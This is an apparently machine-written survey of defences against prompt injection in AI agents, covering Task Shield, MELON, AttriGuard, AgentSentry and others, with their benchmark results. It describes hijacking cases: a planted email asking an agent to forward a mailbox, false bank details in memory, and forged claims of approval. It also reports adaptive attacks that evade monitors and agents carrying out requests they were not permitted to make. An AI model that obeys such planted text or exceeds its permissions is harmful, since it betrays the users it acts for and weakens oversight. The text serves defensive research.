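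The most damaging criticism was mathematical. In 2009 Thomas Stibor and colleagues proved that the algorithm's signal processing amounts to a collection of linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a cutoff. The weights above show why. A cell is mature when its total for M is at least its total for N, and

M − N = (2P + D − 2S) − 2S = 2P + D − 4S

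A cell is therefore mature exactly when the sum of 2P + D − 4S over its lifetime is zero or more. The migration threshold affects how many readings are summed, but the cutoff of zero is the same for every cell.

Linear classifiers cannot represent some simple patterns. Suppose a server is normally busy by day and quiet at night, so heavy traffic at night and light traffic by day are suspicious. A linear classifier would add a to a score for heavy traffic and b for night, and raise an alarm when the score reaches c. An alarm for heavy traffic at night requires a + b ≥ c, and an alarm for light traffic by day requires 0 ≥ c. To avoid false alarms in the two normal cases, a and b must each be less than c. But then a + b < 2c, and 2c ≤ c because c ≤ 0, so a + b < c. This contradicts the first requirement, so no choice of a, b and c works.

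A designer can get around this by supplying a signal that already measures how far traffic departs from its usual level for the hour. The linear rule would then work, but the designer would have done the difficult part beforehand. Defenders of the algorithm can also point out that the proof covers only how the cells process signals. An ordinary linear classifier judges one record at a time, while this algorithm uses a changing population of cells to link a stream of measurements to programs. That is a real difference, but the algorithm makes these links by coincidence in time, which caused the false alarms in the port-scan tests. A convincing defence would show that the algorithm beats a plain linear classifier given the same signals averaged over the same periods.

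### What later products kept

Somayaji (2007) judged that biological metaphors had done more to describe malicious software than to improve defences against it. Later products mostly support this view, because they kept the idea of monitoring behaviour but used little of the immunology.

Forrest's work led most directly to Primary Response, a product that Sana Security sold to protect servers. According to Forrest and colleagues' 2008 review, the product's first layer prevented attackers from inserting code into programs, which also blocked most mimicry. Its second layer blocked unusual system calls only if they changed files, and checked the details of those calls. This narrowed the search from anything unusual to unusual actions that could do damage. Hewlett-Packard sold a network product that limited how fast a computer could open new connections if it suddenly began opening many, a response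 similar to pH's delays.

Signatures like those Kephart's system extracted became less useful as viruses multiplied. He had calculated that there would be ten million DOS viruses by January 2000 if the trend continued, though he warned against trusting the figure. In Fortune's *To catch a cyberthief* (2009), a Symantec manager put the number of viruses in the tens of millions. Criminals were generating them automatically, so each visitor to a malicious website could receive a slightly different version. Lists of known viruses could not keep up, and lists of approved software were too restrictive. Symantec therefore also monitored running programs and tried to stop them just before they did something seriously harmful. Some security products also still use decoys, planting files to detect ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment.

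To stop a program just before it does harm, a monitor needs a description of harmful actions, but many actions are harmful only in some circumstances. Somayaji and Forrest gave the example of changing a computer's configuration files, which is routine for an administrator but a security violation for an outsider.

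## Judging an agent's input by the actions it causes

The monitors for Unix programs could compare a program's behaviour only with its own past. An AI agent usually also has a written request from its user, so a defence can compare each proposed action with that request. The defence can also rerun a step with some of the text changed, to find out which text led to the action.

### Task, cause and harm

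Behaviour-based defences for agents check whether an action serves the user's task, whether outside text caused it, or whether it would do harm. The answers often differ:

| Action | Serves the user's task | Caused by outside text | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding the whole mailbox because an email requested it (B) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Logging in to a supplier's portal because its notice said to (A) | Yes | Partly | No |
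| Pricing every dish on a menu because the footer said to, when the user asked about one | No | Yes | Barely |
| Deleting the wrong files by mistake | No | No | Yes |

The menu example comes from *The Task Shield* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which argues that an agent should ignore the footer even though obeying it would do little damage. Obeying it would waste the user's money on computation, and users can't predict what an agent will do if it takes suggestions from strangers. The deleted files involve no attacker, so a test of cause would miss them.

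### Task Shield

Task Shield tests whether an action serves the user's task. A language model extracts every instruction from each message and keeps the user's instructions as a list of goals. When an instruction appears in a tool's output or in the agent's own plan, the model scores how much it contributes to each goal, from 0 to 1, and adds up the scores. If the total is zero, Task Shield sends the agent a warning and a reminder of the user's goals. It also blocks any tool call that scores zero.

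A step can score well even if it helps the task only indirectly. If a user asks for a meeting room, the agent has to check which rooms are free before it can book one. Logging in to the supplier's portal (A) should pass for the same reason, but forwarding the mailbox (B) does not help pay the bills.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the strongest of three existing attacks succeeded 47.7% of the time without a defence and 2.1% with Task Shield. Under attack, the agent completed 69.8% of its users' tasks with Task Shield and 50.1% without it, because a hijacked agent often abandons the original task. The researchers did not test adaptive attacks. The cutoff of zero is lenient, since an attacker's instruction needs only a slight connection to the user's task to pass.

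### Blocking consequential actions

The simplest test of harm is a fixed rule, such as requiring the user's approval for every payment. No email can override such a rule, but the rule applies equally to the electricity bill and a fraudulent invoice.

A classifier can be more selective. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes one that checks each tool call by the company's coding agent and blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for manual approval. The classifier is meant for more than hijacking, because Anthropic had seen incidents in which an overeager model took actions its user hadn't intended.

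Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it would not have prevented the dangerous action in 11% of cases.

Forwarding a mailbox to a stranger is an easy case for such a classifier. Paying suppliers is harder, because every payment is irreversible and goes outside the user's environment. If an assistant's job is to pay bills, the classifier must either interrupt every payment or use some other evidence to identify suspicious ones.

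### MELON

A hijacked agent tends to do the same thing whatever its user asked for. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test what caused an action. At each step, it runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a neutral instruction to summarise the outside text and carry out any instructions in it. If both runs propose a similar tool call, the call probably came from the outside text, and MELON stops the agent.

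The altered run may act on the planted instruction sooner than the normal run, since it has no other task to finish. MELON therefore stores every call from the altered run and compares each new call in the normal run with all of them.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON cut the average success rate of four existing attacks from 16.1% to 0.24%. When there was no attack, it also cut the share of tasks completed from 80.4% to 68.0%. The portal notice (A) illustrates one reason for this drop. An agent told to carry out any instructions and an agent trying to pay the bill would both log in to the portal. Because the two calls match, MELON would probably stop a legitimate login.

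### How AttriGuard works

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, do the reverse. They keep the user's request and weaken the outside text:

1. The agent reads everything as usual and proposes a tool call.
2. Another model rewrites the outside text to keep its facts but reduce its commanding force. Data laid out like a tool call becomes an ordinary sentence. A direct order to send a report becomes a statement that, according to the text, the report should be sent.
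3. AttriGuard asks the agent for the same step again, with the same request and the same record of past actions, but with the rewritten text.
4. The proposed call survives if the replay includes the same tool with the same arguments. If only the tool matches, a third model judges whether the proposed call is still consistent with the user's task.
5. If the call survives, the software runs it in its original form. Otherwise the agent receives an empty result and a warning to carry on with the user's task.

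Holding the history fixed in step 3 removes a common source of false alarms. If the replay started from the beginning, the agent might pay the bills in a different order, and the two runs would soon differ for reasons unrelated to any attack.

He and colleagues define the quantity they would ideally measure as the control effect of the outside text on a call c:

CE(c) = log p(c | original text) − log p(c | weakened text)

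Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of proposing a call with the original text and a 3% chance with the weakened text. The control effect is then ln(0.90/0.03) ≈ 3.4. If the chance falls only to 80%, the effect is about 0.12. Commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so AttriGuard instead replays the agent once with the weakened text and checks whether the call still appears.

After rewriting, the email with the request to forward the mailbox (B) only states that the mailbox should go to a certain address. The user asked the agent to pay the bills, and nothing in that statement makes forwarding the mailbox part of that task. In the replay, the agent would probably pay the next bill instead of repeating the forwarding call.

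The portal notice (A) becomes a statement that customers must log in before paying. The agent still has a bill to pay, so it should still make the call to log in. AttriGuard can therefore let an agent follow a useful outside instruction that a strict rule based on origin would block.

The fake documentation that told coding agents to buy a licence is a harder test. An agent that believes it needs a licence to fix an error has a reason to buy one, however mildly the page is worded. AttriGuard has a stronger setting that also weakens stated reasons, so a payment described as required becomes one that is claimed to be relevant. That might stop the purchase, but it might also stop the portal login.

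Acting directly on the weakened text would be simpler, but rewriting can lose details the agent needs. In tests without attacks, a GPT-4.1-mini agent that acted on the weakened text completed 61.8% of tasks, compared with 70.6% for the normal version of AttriGuard.

### What AttriGuard stopped

He et al. tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four models and four fixed attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. They report a utility loss of about 3%, but the effect varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed more tasks with AttriGuard than without it (67.4% versus 57.6%), while Llama 3.3 completed fewer (54.3% versus 59.8%).

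Llama did worst on travel tasks, where utility fell by roughly 20%. Some of these tasks take up to 18 tool calls, and each call has to survive its own replay. If a legitimate call survived 98% of the time, the chance that all 18 would survive is

0.98^18 ≈ 0.70

so about 30% of such tasks would have at least one false alarm.

AttriGuard uses about twice as many tokens as an undefended agent, and on Gemini it raised the average task time from 11 seconds to 32. CaMeL, which commits to a plan before reading outside data, also stopped every fixed attack, but it took 165 seconds per task and completed only 38% of tasks when there was no attack.

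The adaptive test used 61 AgentDojo cases and gave an attacker who knew the defence up to 200 attempts at each. On Gemini 2.5, attacks succeeded against AttriGuard in four of the 61 cases (6.6%). Against three other defences that had done well on fixed attacks, the success rate ranged from 29.5% to 82.0% (MELON). Raising the limit to 500 attempts did not change the success rate against AttriGuard, but the rate against MELON rose to 90.2%. On Llama 3.3, the rate against AttriGuard was 9.8%.

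This is good evidence that weakening the outside text is more robust than masking the user's request. However, the researchers used a stronger setting for the adaptive test than for the main results, so the 3% loss and the 6.6% success rate come from different settings. With GPT-4.1-mini, the stronger setting reduced completed tasks by about three more percentage points.

All the successful attacks made the agent visit a particular website. An agent might reasonably do that to look something up, so the defense allowed the call.

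### AgentSentry

AttriGuard blocks a suspicious call but leaves the planted text in the agent's context. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes the text and lets the agent continue. Whenever a tool returns something, AgentSentry saves the state of the task and tries the next step under different conditions, without carrying out any of the resulting calls. In one trial, it replaces the user's request with an instruction to the model to find passages that attempt to control the agent. It cuts any such passages and tries the step again with the user's request restored.

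The main score is the share of trials in which the agent proposes action a with the full text, minus the share with the cut text:

S = p(a | request, full text) − p(a | request, cut text)

The researchers ran each condition once, so each share was 0 or 1. For the mailbox request (B), the agent proposes forwarding when it reads the full email but not when it reads the cut version, so S = 1. AgentSentry continues from the cut version, and the agent goes back to paying bills. For the portal notice (A), the probe should find nothing to cut, because the designers instructed it not to treat an ordinary procedure as an attempt at control.

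Zhang and colleagues compared their system with earlier defences on AgentDojo. These are the GPT-4o results, averaged over three kinds of attack, with false alarms as a share of harmless tasks:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 50.4% | 0% |
| Task Shield | 4.9% | 53.1% | 22.7% |
| MELON | 1.0% | 30.3% | 23.7% |
| AttriGuard | 4.2% | 72.3% | 25.8% |
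| AgentSentry | 0% | 74.1% | 2.1% |

On each of three models, none of 949 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry. Agents using it completed an average of 76.1% of their tasks under attack, and false alarm rates ranged from 2.1% to 5.2%. They completed many of those tasks because AgentSentry lets them continue after an alarm. On one set of office tasks, the full version completed 92.3% under attack, while a version that stopped after an alarm completed 55.4%.

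AttriGuard did worse here than in its own paper. Across the three models, between 1.5% and 7.3% of attacks succeeded against it, and it raised false alarms on 21% to 26% of harmless tasks. The studies used different models, and He and colleagues had excluded some tasks and may have tuned their own system better than a rival team would. The false alarm rate is easier to reconcile with the small loss of utility in the original paper, because GPT-4o's completion rate without attacks fell only from 78.4% to 73.2% in the new test, presumably because the agent often recovered after a blocked call.

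If one task in 1,000 contained an attack, even the 2.1% rate would mean about 21 false alarms for each attack. A false alarm would do less damage than blocking the task, since the agent keeps working, but the cut could still remove something the agent needed.

AgentSentry also performed worse outside the standard benchmark. In longer tasks, where planted text might take effect many steps later or pass through memory, 11 of 96 attacks (11.5%) succeeded against AgentSentry, compared with 71 against AttriGuard. In a separate test of attacks aimed at AgentSentry's own mechanism, 19 worked on an undefended agent, and two of those also worked against AgentSentry. That test tried a fixed set of variations instead of searching for a successful attack, so it was less demanding than AttriGuard's.

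### Why tests of cause need provenance

AttriGuard and AgentSentry have to know which text to weaken or cut. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, make this requirement explicit, because their software has to keep outside passages separate before the model reads everything as one stream. When an agent proposes a consequential action Y, CausalArmor removes one piece of context X at a time and measures the change:

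Δ_X = log P(Y | everything) − log P(Y | everything except X)

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of sending a file. The chance would be 70% without the user's request and 1% without a certain email. The request's influence is ln(0.80/0.70) ≈ 0.13 and the email's is ln(0.80/0.01) ≈ 4.4. Because the email has much more influence than the request, CausalArmor has another model clean the email before the agent tries again.

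If the software had mixed up the two labels, the influences would be the same, but the action would appear to come overwhelmingly from the user. The calculation measures how much each piece of text influences the action, but it can't determine who wrote the text or whether that person had the right to give orders.

An input can strongly influence an agent's action without being an attack. *The Why Behind the Action*, by Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes an agent that refunded a customer who had only asked about a late delivery. The researchers traced the decision to a memory of earlier refunds that had scored well. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) argues that causal signals can make legitimate tool use look like an attack.

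Tests of cause need less from provenance than FIDES does. They need to know which passages came from outside, but they still let an outside passage affect what the agent does. They also have the same labelling problems. If the false bank details (D) reached the agent as its own trusted notes, AttriGuard would not weaken them. It also replays the agent's past outputs word for word, so it does not weaken an instruction that the agent has already repeated in its reasoning. CausalArmor hides such reasoning after it detects an attack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only while the original source can still be recovered.

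Task Shield also has to identify the user's messages, since these define the goals, whereas a rule against deleting files can be applied without knowing who wrote anything.

### When the user delegates the decision

Jia and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to complete a to-do list, which says to pay the electricity bill and buy groceries. Those items are outside text, but following them is the user's task. If an attacker can edit the list, any item they add will serve that task as well as the others do. Task Shield would allow the new item, and it would probably survive AttriGuard's test too.

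MELON has the opposite problem. It raised false alarms on nine harmless AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, and in all nine the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms identified real risks, because nobody had verified the instructions. That would justify a warning, but an assistant that stops whenever its user tells it to follow outside instructions can't complete those tasks.

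He and colleagues excluded cases of complete delegation and attacks that work only through the agent's written reply. These exclusions removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases. The researchers kept cases of partial delegation, where a user might, for instance, ask an agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. An attacker who wants the email to reach Carol still has to add an instruction to the page that the user never authorised, which AttriGuard can detect. But an attacker who is content for it to reach Bob could just change the page's language.

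They reply that AttriGuard identifies the cause correctly when a user delegates completely, since the user did authorise the agent to follow the list. A test of cause can't settle the remaining question of whether the list is authentic.

### Expected tools and plain text

An attacker can hijack an agent without making it use an unusual tool. If a user asks an agent to summarise a document and publish the result, an attacker can change what the agent publishes without changing the sequence of tools it uses. System-call monitors that ignored the details of each call could miss attacks for a similar reason.

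An altered detail is easy to catch when the user's request contains the correct one. Jia and colleagues describe an agent that should confirm a meeting with Alice but addresses the email to Bob, which a judge can check against the name in the request. But a request to pay this month's bills contains no account numbers, so a payment to the wrong account looks like exactly what the user asked for. Both attacks that beat AgentSentry in the test of its own mechanism were of this second kind. The outside text presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so there was no command to remove.

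Newer defences check arguments separately. *ActGuard* (2026) predicts which tools the agent is likely to need at each step, investigates calls to any others, and uses a different check for contaminated arguments in calls to the expected tools. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that tamper with the user's own task, describes two more defences. DRIFT compares calls with a planned sequence of tools and a checklist of parameters. If a call would change something, ARGUS allows it only when the user's request, or content that does not look anomalous, supports it. These checks should help when the correct value is in the request or the false one looks odd. They have little basis for flagging a false but believable account number in a supplier's usual format.

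An attack can also work without a tool call. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON and found that about 73% worked through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. AttriGuard doesn't check written replies either, so the user has to judge whether the advice is sound.

### Judges that are also models

Task Shield relies on a language model to extract and score instructions, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Text that can mislead the agent might also mislead that model.

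One response is to limit what the judge sees. AttriGuard's judge sees the user's task, the proposed call and the calls from the replay, but not the web page or email behind them. In the adaptive test, attempts to manipulate AttriGuard's own models failed, which He and colleagues attribute to the models' narrow instructions and limited context. Google uses a similar approach in Chrome, where a separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks each action before it reaches the browser. According to Google Cloud, the critic analyses only the action's metadata and vetoes any action that doesn't match the user's goal.

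A judge that never reads the attacker's page has less evidence, although it is harder to manipulate. It could recognize that forwarding a mailbox has nothing to do with paying bills, but it might need the notice the designers withheld to decide whether a portal login was necessary.

### Irreversible actions

An alarm can come too late, because an agent can't take back a payment or an email. Zhu and colleagues left one detector out of their comparison because it finds an injection only after the agent has acted. MELON, AttriGuard and Task Shield all check a tool call before the software runs it.

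Checking each call beforehand can still fail, because a harmless-looking step can prepare for a harmful one. In some of Zhang and colleagues' longer tasks, the agent read more private material than it needed and then included it in a message to the correct recipient. AgentSentry checks for gradual changes over three successive steps as well as sudden ones. When the researchers switched this feature off, successful attacks of this kind rose from 7 to 43 out of 48.

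A late alarm can even make matters worse. Willison (2026) describes a case in which auto mode's classifier allowed a malicious process to start and then blocked the agent's attempt to stop it. He recommends running agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access and no passwords or keys. This is sound advice for a coding agent, which can do most of its work on a copy of the user's files. It is harder to follow for an assistant that pays bills, because the assistant needs access to a real bank account.

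## Cases where origin and behaviour disagree

The email assistant's four inputs cover every combination of trusted or untrusted origin and harmless or harmful effect. The table lists each input's origin as the software recorded it, which may be wrong.

| Input | Recorded origin | Effect | Provenance-based defence | Behaviour-based defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C. User's note of payment terms | Trusted | Harmless | Allows its use | Allows its use |
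| B. Request to forward the mailbox | Untrusted | Harmful | Blocks the forwarding | Blocks the forwarding |
| A. Supplier's true portal notice | Untrusted | Harmless | Blocks the login | Usually allows the login |
| D. False bank details in memory | Trusted | Harmful | Allows the payment | Usually allows the payment |

The supplier's notice (A) comes from an outsider but is harmless. A strict provenance rule blocks the login because the notice prompted it. Task Shield or AttriGuard would probably allow it, because logging in helps to pay the bill.

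Both kinds of defence tend to miss the false bank details (D). The provenance-based defence misses them because their label is wrong, and the behaviour-based defence misses them because paying suppliers is the assistant's job. Better tracking could correct the label, but it would not help with the portal notice, because the supplier really is an outsider.

Labels can be wrong in conversation summaries as well as in memory. When a conversation becomes too long, an agent's software often has a model summarise the earlier part. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) describes a case in which the software labels a quotation in such a summary as the user's own words, and the component that approves actions relies on that label. *The Troy Moment* (2026) cites a similar problem, in which an agent may later treat false permissions in its memory as real.

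A harmful input can also come from a source that is correctly labelled as trusted. If the user mistypes an account number, a correct record of who typed it won't stop the payment. *ContextLure* (2026) argues that provenance can establish where information came from, but that a separate policy must determine which actions are permitted. It recommends checking every consequential tool call against an independently kept record of permissions.

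### Outside instructions that a task needs

Most tests of agent defences contain few inputs like the portal notice. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo require an agent to change its plan after reading something. An agent asked to pay a named bill, for example, can plan both steps (read the file, send the money) before it starts. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan therefore loses little utility on AgentDojo.

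Li and colleagues built AgentDyn, a benchmark with 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. They combined these with malicious tasks to produce 560 attack cases. Every task requires replanning and contains at least one outside instruction that the agent has to follow. In one, a bank won't make a payment of more than $500 until the agent fetches a one-time password from the user's inbox. In another, a GitHub conflict message includes an instruction to download the latest version before uploading changes. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

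The researchers tested ten defences. These are the results for four of them and for an agent with no defence. All used GPT-4o except Meta SecAlign, which is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injection:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
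| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks because it sets its plan before reading outside data and can't add steps later, such as fetching a password. DRIFT also starts from a plan but can approve some departures from it, so it did better than CaMeL, though it still completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent. PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injections in outside text, often flagged helpful instructions as attacks.

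DRIFT's losses show that judging actions is not enough on its own. A defence that fixes its list of expected actions at the start will reject legitimate steps that become necessary later. *ActGuard* avoids this by updating its list of likely tools at each step. In AgentDyn runs without attacks, agents completed 48.3% of tasks with ActGuard and 46.7% with no defence. ActGuard also cut the attack success rate from 51.1% to 2.1%.

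*AgentWatcher* (2026) reports a similar result for another monitor, with no successful attacks and 48.3% of tasks completed. It also notes that some loss of utility is hard to avoid because helpful and malicious instructions can be inherently difficult to tell apart. This is true of some of AgentDyn's helpful instructions. One web page offers 50% off the next purchase to anyone who enters their shopping account's email address. In another task, a friend emails her username and password and asks the user to buy a light bulb through her account. A careful person might refuse both, so some of what the benchmark counts as excessive caution may be reasonable.

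Meta SecAlign's results are not directly comparable with the GPT-4o ones. The undefended Llama model completed only 10% of tasks, and it is unclear why training against injection would raise this to 55%. The defences are also harder to compare because Li and colleagues told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which rules out the kind of endorsement that PRUDENTIA relies on. They did this because agents kept stopping at unexpected steps. The results therefore apply to agents working entirely alone.

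In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences using AgentPI, a separate benchmark whose tasks require agents to act on what they find, for instance by following a configuration file. They also concluded that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress outside information.

### Older models and weak attacks

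Li and colleagues mainly tested four models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, which were already old when the study appeared in February 2026. They chose these models because developers had probably trained newer ones on the standard attack, which would hide the defences' weaknesses. They also acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models. With no added defence, the standard attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.9% of the time, and an adaptive attack they designed by hand succeeded 3.0% of the time.

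The attack success rates are therefore weak evidence about current agents, but the findings on utility are stronger evidence. CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models tested, including the newer ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, PIGuard reduced the share of tasks completed from 71.7% to 13.3%.

Some of the defences also look less secure against stronger attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates attacks automatically, raised the attack success rate on AgentDyn from 6.6% to 14.8% against PIGuard and from 3.6% to 7.7% against DRIFT, both with GPT-4o mini.

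In *SecPO* (October 2026), Chen, Peng and colleagues reported a more encouraging result. They trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B on attacks that another model had refined over many attempts. The trained model completed 71.7% of AgentDyn's tasks, the same share as before training, while the standard attack's success rate fell from 22.0% to zero. This is good evidence that a model can use helpful outside instructions and still resist simple attacks. However, the researchers ran their adaptive attacks only on other benchmarks, not on AgentDyn, where an attacker could imitate the helpful instructions. On AgentDojo, an attacker with 800 attempts per case succeeded in 8.8% of cases.

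Chen and colleagues also define prompt injection narrowly, excluding cases where the agent has to work out whether a source is trusted and cases where it needs to follow an outside instruction that fits the user's request. They argue that it is usually clear which inputs are trusted, such as an email from someone the user knows. But if a thief takes over an old supplier's account, the thief's emails will also appear to come from someone the user knows.

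### Claims of permission

An outsider can also influence an agent without instructing it, by claiming that someone has already approved an action. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email in which the sender requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent would deny someone a legitimate refund if it ignored a real approval, or give money away if it acted on a false one.

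They analyse such cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to pass on information depends on the norms of the setting. A patient's test results may go to her doctor, for example, but the same results should not go to her employer. Each norm has five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend from sharing information to taking actions:

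| Parameter | Question for the agent | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | An employee, or someone posing as one |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | Whoever owns the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests does it affect? | The company paying the refund |
| Information type | What data or action does it involve? | A payment |
| Transmission principle | What authorises it? | The department head's approval, if it exists |

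Origin is only one of the five things an agent has to get right. A provenance-based defence mainly checks the sender, while a behaviour-based defence mainly checks the action and who receives the result. Either can miss a false claim about authorisation. An agent that gets all five right still has to judge whether the action is legitimate, for instance whether it serves the user and is fair to other people.

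### The paired emails

To test how well models and detectors handle such claims, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian created 4,200 pairs of nearly identical business emails that differ in one clause. In one pair, the first email claims that company policy already authorises the user's assistant to send acknowledgements, while the second just says that an automated reply would be fine. Neither contains typical attack phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions.

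The researchers first tested whether two of Meta's injection detectors could tell the versions apart. On AUROC, a ranking score where 0.5 is no better than guessing, Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59. These low scores are not surprising, because the detectors look for attack phrases and saw only the email, while the assistant's permission depended on the user's request.

The researchers then gave the emails to an assistant that could send mail. Some users had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should never have replied. Others had asked it to send replies, so it should nearly always have done so. These are the shares of cases in which it sent an email:

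| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, claim of authority | Replies requested, neutral email | Replies requested, claim of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The claim of authority added only about four percentage points for Llama and three for SecAlign. Both models failed mainly by answering ordinary emails when the user had asked for a summary. SecAlign did much worse than the model it was based on, despite its training against injection. The researchers suggest that this training may have taught it to resist the typical form of an injection, which these emails lack. SecAlign may also have completed so many tasks on AgentDyn because it acts more readily on ordinary outside text, though neither study tested this.

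SecAlign was also worse at reporting attacks. In a separate test, the researchers asked both models to summarise emails containing 4,300 injections written by people and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent any mail, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%.

A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted nearly all the original emails that claimed authority, but attacks succeeded in nearly every scenario once a second copy of the model could revise the emails over several rounds.

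### Working out what the user has allowed

Agents can exceed their permissions even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user lets an agent handle certain requests from another person, without listing what is off limits. That person later asks for something outside the permission. In some runs this was the first request, and in others it followed between one and ten legitimate ones. These are the shares of cases in which the agent carried out the forbidden request:

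| Model | Without earlier requests | After legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The history gave the agents examples of what the user had meant. They still carried out over 90% of permitted requests, so it had not just made them more cautious. But the researchers warn that an attacker who influences the early exchanges could teach an agent that it has broader permission than it does. LISYS had a similar weakness, because an attacker could make a hostile connection seem normal by repeating it.

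An assistant can also act as if permission for one request covered another. In a further 100 scenarios, a colleague forwards an email from an outside contact and asks the assistant to do two things. One is an internal job the user has authorised, such as creating a ticket. The other is to send the outside contact a message the user has not approved, such as a commitment to a vendor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message 6% of the time, GPT-5.4 34% and GPT-5.2 65%. When the user had also said that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models sent none.

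Labelling the email by its source can't prevent this mistake, because both requests come from the same colleague in the same message. Requiring the user's approval for emails to outside recipients can prevent it. The paired emails are harder to handle with a rule about actions, because sending the same acknowledgement is right for one user and wrong for another. A defence has to compare the action with what that user asked for.

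### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some attacks will remain however carefully an agent weighs the evidence. Suppose a supplier's usual address sends an email saying that the company has changed banks. In one situation the news is true, and in the other a thief has taken over the account and written exactly the same email. The argument has four premises:

1. An agent decides from what it can observe, which includes its instructions, its memory, the messages it has read and the results of any checks.
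2. Some of the claims it observes are ones it can't verify before it has to act.
3. For some action, there is a pair of situations that look exactly the same to the agent. The action is appropriate in one, but in the other an attacker has produced the same observations and the action is inappropriate.
4. An agent that makes the same observations has the same probability of acting.

Call this probability p. The agent pays the thief with probability p and wrongly refuses the genuine supplier with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to

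p + (1 − p) = 1

so at least one of them must be 50% or more. An agent that pays 20% of the time would be robbed in 20% of the fraudulent cases and would refuse 80% of the genuine ones. Better reasoning can change p, but it can't make p different in the two situations.

The argument also applies to an agent's judgement of what is legitimate. In another of the researchers' examples, an email asks the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. If this is true, confirming serves the user. If an attacker invented the complaint, the same reasoning leads the agent to do what they want.

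Agents may still make few mistakes despite this result. If 1 in 1,000 such emails is fraudulent, an agent that always pays is wrong 0.1% of the time, and one that always refuses is wrong 99.9% of the time. Refusing is still the better policy if paying a fraudulent request does more than 999 times as much harm as refusing a genuine one. The ratio could easily be that high for a large payment, but is less likely to be for a meeting confirmation. The best policy therefore depends on the action, even when the agent has equally good evidence about each.

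### Verification, asking the user and signed messages

The third premise is the easiest to attack, because a check can make the two situations look different. An employee could phone the supplier on a number the company already had, and only the real supplier would confirm the change. Similarly, in Zscaler's test with the fake DeBank page, no model rated the copy as genuine when it could compare it with the real page. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that verification can resolve a particular case, but they reply that each method covers only some claims, while an attacker can choose among endless false ones. The check also needs a reliable source. Comparing the new account number with the assistant's memory would not help if the attacker had already planted the same number there.

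Asking the user works well when the user knows the answer, as when a department head is asked whether she approved a refund. But a user who has only seen the supplier's email knows no more about the new bank account than the agent does, so the user can't tell whether the change is genuine either. Frequent questions also defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent, and users who get too many start approving requests without reading them.

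Digital signatures can show that a message came from whoever holds a particular key. They would stop a forged approval from the department head if nobody had stolen her key and the agent required a signature. But *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) points out that a message can be impossible to forge and still be untrue, and that even a sentence an agent retrieves and cites correctly may not be evidence of consent. For instance, the department head's signed approval of last month's refund does not cover this month's. Signatures also wouldn't have helped in the scenarios with two requests, because the colleague really had sent both.

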